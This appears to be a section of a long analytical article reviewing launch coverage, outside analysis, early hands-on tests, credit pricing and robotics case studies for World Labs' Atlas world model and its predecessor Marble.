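Most outside coverage of Atlas was written by people who hadn't used it. Journalists repeated World Labs' claims about reconstruction and robot simulation, and several writers analysed the same published material more closely. The only detailed hands-on test seems to be Zhang's for ifanr, which covers invented scenes. As of early December 2026, no outsider appears to have published a test of Atlas on a real place they had photographed, or any results with robots.

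### Launch coverage

SiliconANGLE emphasized robots the most, describing accurate simulations for robot training as World Labs' "real target" and visual effects and games as further applications. SiliconANGLE may be right about the company's long-term plans, since World Labs had just bought SceniX, but the launch post lists robot simulation as only part of one of Atlas's four uses.

SiliconANGLE also wrote that robots could "navigate through and interact with" a space a developer had filmed on a phone. The launch demonstrations support the claim about navigation, at least for what the robot's cameras would see, but not the one about interaction.

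In the same article, SiliconANGLE compared Atlas with the work of Odyssey, which makes interactive simulated worlds; Yann LeCun's AMI Labs, which works on planning in the physical world; and Niantic Spatial, which maps real places. Atlas doesn't choose a robot's actions, so SiliconANGLE overstated its scope by suggesting that it was an attempt to unify all of these capabilities. SiliconANGLE also pointed out that the real test would come once ordinary users could try to replicate World Labs' results in complex, real places.

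Two Chinese reports, Zhang's launch-day article and one from DoNews, called Atlas the world's first multimodal world model. That claim is hard to defend because World Labs' own Marble had accepted text, images, video and rough 3D layouts a year earlier. World Labs described Atlas more modestly in its launch post, as "our next-generation world model".

Enthusiasm from people who had only seen the demonstrations is also easy to mistake for a user's review. The person who posted *Atlas by World Labs* on Product Hunt, a site where people recommend new products, was excited about reconstructing a real room from a couple of photos. But the listing describes a product in early access and includes no account of the poster reconstructing a room.

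Independent reporting on Atlas was difficult at launch because World Labs published no technical paper or prices and didn't name any of the partners who had access. With those names, journalists could have asked partners what Atlas got wrong, how many attempts a good result took and whether they would pay for it.

### Analysis without access

Rubloff, who edits the specialist site Radiance Fields, gave the clearest technical account of the launch. The article explains how Atlas converts depth into splats and covers robot simulation in one sentence. That balance is closer to the launch post's than SiliconANGLE's is.

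虎嗅网 asked in its headline whether Atlas is really a world model. It concluded that Atlas is a simulator by the definition World Labs had published in June, because Atlas outputs geometry that a program can measure, such as the diameter of a cup or the distance from a table to a wall.

A user can take these measurements, but their accuracy depends on the viewing direction, as in the doorway example. A 2.5% depth error changes the measured width of an 8-centimetre cup by only 2 millimetres. But if the table edge is 2 metres from the camera and the wall behind it is 3.5 metres away, 2.5% errors in opposite directions change the measured gap between them by about 14 centimetres.

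The article's conclusion depends on World Labs' own definition too. Johnson was more cautious and placed Atlas between a renderer and a simulator.

In a better comparison, 虎嗅网 likened World Labs' standard for robot simulations, that they should rank policies correctly, to the Wright brothers' wind tunnel. A model wing can show which of two shapes is better without producing the same lift as a full-size wing. The comparison suits the R2S2R engine, which World Labs tested in this way, better than it suits Atlas.

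A DoNews column said that OpenAI's video generator Sora produces a picture, while Atlas produces a world that a robot can enter and work in. It also described the reconstructed scene as identical to the one in the photos, but that can't be true of surfaces that no photo shows.

A DoNews column divided a world model into three modules. A vision module turns camera images into an internal representation, a memory module learns how the environment changes and predicts what comes next, and a control module determines how to move. The column credited Atlas with advances in vision and memory. The credit for vision seems fair, but the credit for memory is doubtful for a robot that handles objects, because Atlas hasn't been shown to predict how objects respond to a push.

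### Does a robot need new views or an understanding of the scene?

In johnsutor's Hacker News thread, one participant argued that World Labs had overlooked the most interesting use of Atlas in robotics. In this view, a robot already in a kitchen has cameras, so it gains nothing obvious from synthetic views of the same kitchen. It would gain more from what Atlas had to learn to generate such views.

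The participant gave the example of a floor. Atlas can recognise regions that look like floor and fill gaps between them with more floor, which suggests that it has learned something like "a surface you can walk on". A robot could use that concept to plan a route. Developers could instead run a separate network on a point cloud from Atlas to find walkable areas, but the participant considered this inefficient because the point cloud would discard much of Atlas's information about the scene.

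Researchers have a standard way to check whether a network contains this kind of information. They take the list of numbers $h$ that the network computes internally for one patch of an image, and train a very simple classifier on it, called a linear probe:

$$P(\text{floor}) = \sigma(w^{\top}h + b)$$

Training adjusts only $w$ and $b$ and leaves the large network fixed. The function $\sigma$ maps the result to a value between 0 and 1. If the probe can distinguish floor from rug and tabletop in kitchens that were not in its training data, the large network must already compute most of what is needed to recognise floors.

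The objection drew two direct replies. One participant asked what scenario the critic had in mind and pointed out that roboticists already do something similar with vision-language-action models, which take images and an instruction and output robot movements. These models build on what a language model has learned, but the participant warned that they are rather slow. If a model needs half a second for each decision, a robot driving at one metre per second travels 50 centimetres between decisions.

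The other reply came from a World Labs customer, who doubted that Atlas would understand a floor if it was only displaying splats of an existing 3D world. This seems to misunderstand Atlas, since many of the launch results are frames generated without an explicit 3D scene. But a related doubt is reasonable, because a model can learn what floors look like, and that they usually continue behind furniture, without learning that a wet floor is slippery.

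I think the original objection is right about a robot that is already at work, but World Labs was mainly advertising the use of synthetic views to train and test a robot's policy before a team puts the robot in the kitchen. Probing Atlas's internal representations wouldn't solve the problem of unseen areas. If Atlas wrongly predicts that the floor continues behind the kitchen island, a probe would probably label that area "floor" and the robot would still fall down the step.

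Another participant in the thread wondered whether developers could turn Atlas into a robot policy by having it generate actions the way it generates images. They would need recordings that pair camera images with robot actions, and World Labs hasn't announced such a version. It is also unclear whether visual knowledge carries over to action well enough for this to work. Vincent Sitzmann, a researcher at MIT, told Ars Technica in July 2026, before Atlas came out, that building physical intelligence on video models is "a bet". Unlike most video models, Atlas works with camera poses and depth, which should help with navigation but offer no obvious advantage for judging how hard to grip an object such as a mug.

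Outsiders can't easily settle this with a probe, because a probe requires the model's internal numbers. They use Atlas through a web app and a developer interface, and World Labs and Zhang list only finished images, video, splats and meshes as outputs.

### Early access, September to November

World Labs gave selected partners access to Atlas on 1 September and let others apply for it. SiliconANGLE reported the same evening that early adopters were posting experiments on X and that first impressions looked "extremely positive". The article didn't describe what they had built, how many attempts they had made or what had failed.

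Posts like these are weak evidence because World Labs chose who got access and people tend to post their best results. Some posts also came from the company itself, including the sample outputs on Ben Mildenhall's X account, to which Rubloff directed readers. The posts can show what Atlas can do, but not how often it works.

Many people in johnsutor's thread were also reacting to the demonstrations. One thought about a dozen phone photos would probably be enough to reconstruct a whole house with good fidelity. Another suggested using it to plan video-game levels, and someone working on projects for museums and travellers asked World Labs for access. Commenters raised more doubts about scene motion than about reconstruction.

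The public could first try Atlas on 5 November through Frameboy, the live demonstration. Its scenes include famous landmarks that World Labs generated from many photos of the real places. Visitors could see how stable these scenes looked as they moved around, but they couldn't upload their own photos or leave some out to see how Atlas would fill the gaps. Viewfinder, which accepts users' own images, was still in closed beta with a waiting list.

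In the Frameboy post, World Labs suggested uses that would make good independent tests, such as inspecting progress on a construction site, where an inspector could compare the generated views with the actual building. But no named construction firm, film studio or robotics company appears to have published a detailed account from the early-access period.

### The first hands-on test

Zhang published a user report on 13 November, the day after the public release. Signing up required a phone number. A Chinese number worked, but Zhang advised users to select the United States or Canada as their region to avoid problems later.

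The test mainly used Chisel, the layout tool. Zhang started with a notebook drawing of small houses, a tree, a smiling sun and a winding path, which an AI model had made for the test. The process went as follows:

1. Chisel generated a reference image from the drawing.
2. A built-in AI agent assembled a plain 3D model, adding doors, windows, signs and camera positions.
3. The agent looked for mistakes such as floating or overlapping shapes, and repaired them.
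4. It offered several versions with different weather, times of day and moods.
5. Atlas rendered the chosen version from all the camera positions.

The user can keep giving the agent instructions, for example to add a late-night snack stall. Chisel also accepts documents, web pages and existing 3D models as input.

Zhang's second scene was a hillside neighbourhood in the city of Chongqing, built from a one-sentence request. Zhang said the finished version had 38 stone steps, five stepped apartment blocks on each side and three light-rail carriages with arms that collect power from an overhead line. It also had eight camera positions with unobstructed views.

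This is an impressive result from one sentence, but much of the credit may belong to the agent. Chisel charges for the agent's work as output from Gemini 4 Argon, a Google model, so Gemini apparently placed the steps and buildings. Atlas then made the plain shapes look like a city. The article calls this "rebuilding" a mountain city, but the scene didn't start from photos of a real street, so there was nothing to compare the 38 steps with.

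Film-makers and game designers can therefore learn quite a lot from the test about how the tools work. It could also interest a robotics team that wants many varied practice scenes. A team that needs a copy of a specific kitchen would use Viewfinder with up to 64 photos. Zhang explained that workflow but did not report a measured reconstruction of a real room.

The public tools also include Relight, which changes the lighting in a splat scene and adds shadows. A robotics team might use it to check whether a policy still recognises a mug in evening light. The team could also do some of this work outside World Labs' software. Rubloff's site reported in mid-November that version 5.3 of the free 3D program Blender can open splats without an add-on, in both formats that Viewfinder exports.

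### What the free credits buy

New users get 10,000 credits. At the prices Zhang listed, they could spend all of them on any one of the following:

| Item | Price in credits | Amount for 10,000 credits |
|---|---|---|
| One frame in Viewfinder | 50 | 200 frames |
| One set of renders in Chisel | 160 | 62 sets |
| One complete splat scene | 5,000 | 2 scenes |
| One million output tokens from Chisel's agent | 10,000 | 1 million tokens |

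The Chisel renders cost more than they appear to because the agent has to build the scene first. Producing 200,000 tokens would cost 2,000 credits. One set of renders and a complete splat scene would bring the total to 7,160 credits, leaving enough for 56 frames in Viewfinder.

A robot policy that needs ten images per second uses up 200 frames in 20 seconds, so the two splat scenes are a much better use of the credits.

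The free credits would also cover the kind of test that World Labs left out of its robot demonstration, comparing generated views with real photos that Atlas didn't receive. Someone could take 64 photos of a kitchen, give Atlas 24 of them and ask it to generate the views from the other 40 positions. That would cost 2,000 credits, or 7,000 with a splat scene, so price probably hasn't kept people from publishing such a test.

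The dollar value of Atlas credits is unclear. Foroudian, writing on 17 November, found no full price list on World Labs' site, but mentioned unverified reports of $5 per splat scene and $0.50 per minute of live exploration. If the $5 figure is right, 1,000 credits cost a dollar, a frame costs 5 cents and the free allowance is worth $10. World Labs' documentation for Marble's developer service lists a rate of 1,250 credits per dollar. At that rate, a splat scene would cost $4 and the allowance would be worth $8, though Atlas credits may not have the same value.

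Both prices are higher than that of an average Marble world. According to World Labs' figures up to 25 June, a world cost $1.71 on average with a recent version of the model, and a high-quality mesh cost another $2.80. Zhang's list includes no price for converting an Atlas scene to a mesh.

The live price of 50 cents per minute, if correct, would matter most to robotics teams. At 15 frames per second, a minute of streaming contains 900 frames, which would cost $45 if bought separately at 5 cents each. A thousand one-minute rollouts at ten images per second would cost $500 as live streams and $30,000 as separate frames. World Labs hasn't announced a way to connect the live version to a robot policy, but the price difference is large enough to make it worth asking about one.

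### Robotics users had reported on Marble

The closest thing to user reports from robotics concerns Marble and comes from World Labs itself. *Scaling Robotic Simulation with Marble* (2025) describes experiments by two researchers, Abhishek Joshi and Hang Yin, who had both worked on widely used simulation software.

Joshi used Marble to make a kitchen and exported it with a collision mesh to the physics engine MuJoCo. The robot, pan, boxes, microwave and bin came from other software. A person then remotely controlled a simulated Franka arm to complete a long task, and Joshi rendered the recording in Blender with the splat kitchen as the setting.

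Yin used Nvidia's Isaac Sim to simulate robots in scenes that Marble had generated. A four-legged ANYmal robot navigated a house, and a Spot robot inspected its kitchen. In another demonstration, a UR10 arm stacked bins in a warehouse. Yin added the arm, conveyor belt and boxes by hand.

World Labs reported that Marble reduced the time needed to prepare environments by more than 90%, but it didn't give a table of hours or say which tasks it had timed. By Joshi's account, a single high-quality environment can take weeks to build and check by conventional methods, whereas Marble produced several usable ones in hours. If "weeks" means two 40-hour weeks, a 90% reduction leaves eight hours, so the figure is at least plausible.

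The 90% reduction applies only to the time spent preparing the environment. If that preparation takes up 40% of a project, the whole project becomes 36% shorter.

The larger "weeks to minutes" claim comes from World Labs' *Generating the World Layer* (2025), the Lightwheel case study. Going from 80 hours to 30 minutes would be a reduction of more than 99%. World Labs published both case studies on the same day, and they may describe different parts of the work.

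To create many environments for RoboFinals, its platform for evaluating robot policies, Lightwheel started from one 360-degree photo or a few casual snapshots of a place. World Labs acknowledged the method's limits, calling the results "digital cousins", a term from Stanford researchers for scenes that have a plausible layout but don't exactly copy the original. These scenes can't show whether a robot will fit through a particular doorway.

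Neither case study includes success rates for robot policies or a comparison between simulated and real robots. The one on Joshi and Yin lists "improved sim-to-real transfer" among its results but describes only experiments run in simulation. The two studies are decent evidence that Marble worlds load into standard robot simulators and save preparation time, but they provide almost no evidence that policies work better as a result.

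Robotics teams could probably keep much of this workflow when Marble closes in January. Yin converted PLY splats and GLB collision meshes for Isaac Sim, and the Atlas tools export both formats. However, nobody appears to have published the steps for Atlas.

World Labs is seeking the attention of robotics researchers. In *李飞飞：从「橱柜模型」到世界模型，机器人需要什么样的 AI ？*, 齐 (2026) reported that Li spoke in November at CoRL, a leading robot learning conference held in Austin, and wrote that the company's work had changed completely in two years. Li co-founded World Labs, so the talk isn't a user report. On its home page after the public release, World Labs still described the projects in its community showcase as built with Marble.

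The lack of robot results with Atlas is only weak evidence against it. The public has had access for about three weeks, and a study that compares several policies in simulation and on a real arm can take months. Partners with earlier access may have unpublished results.
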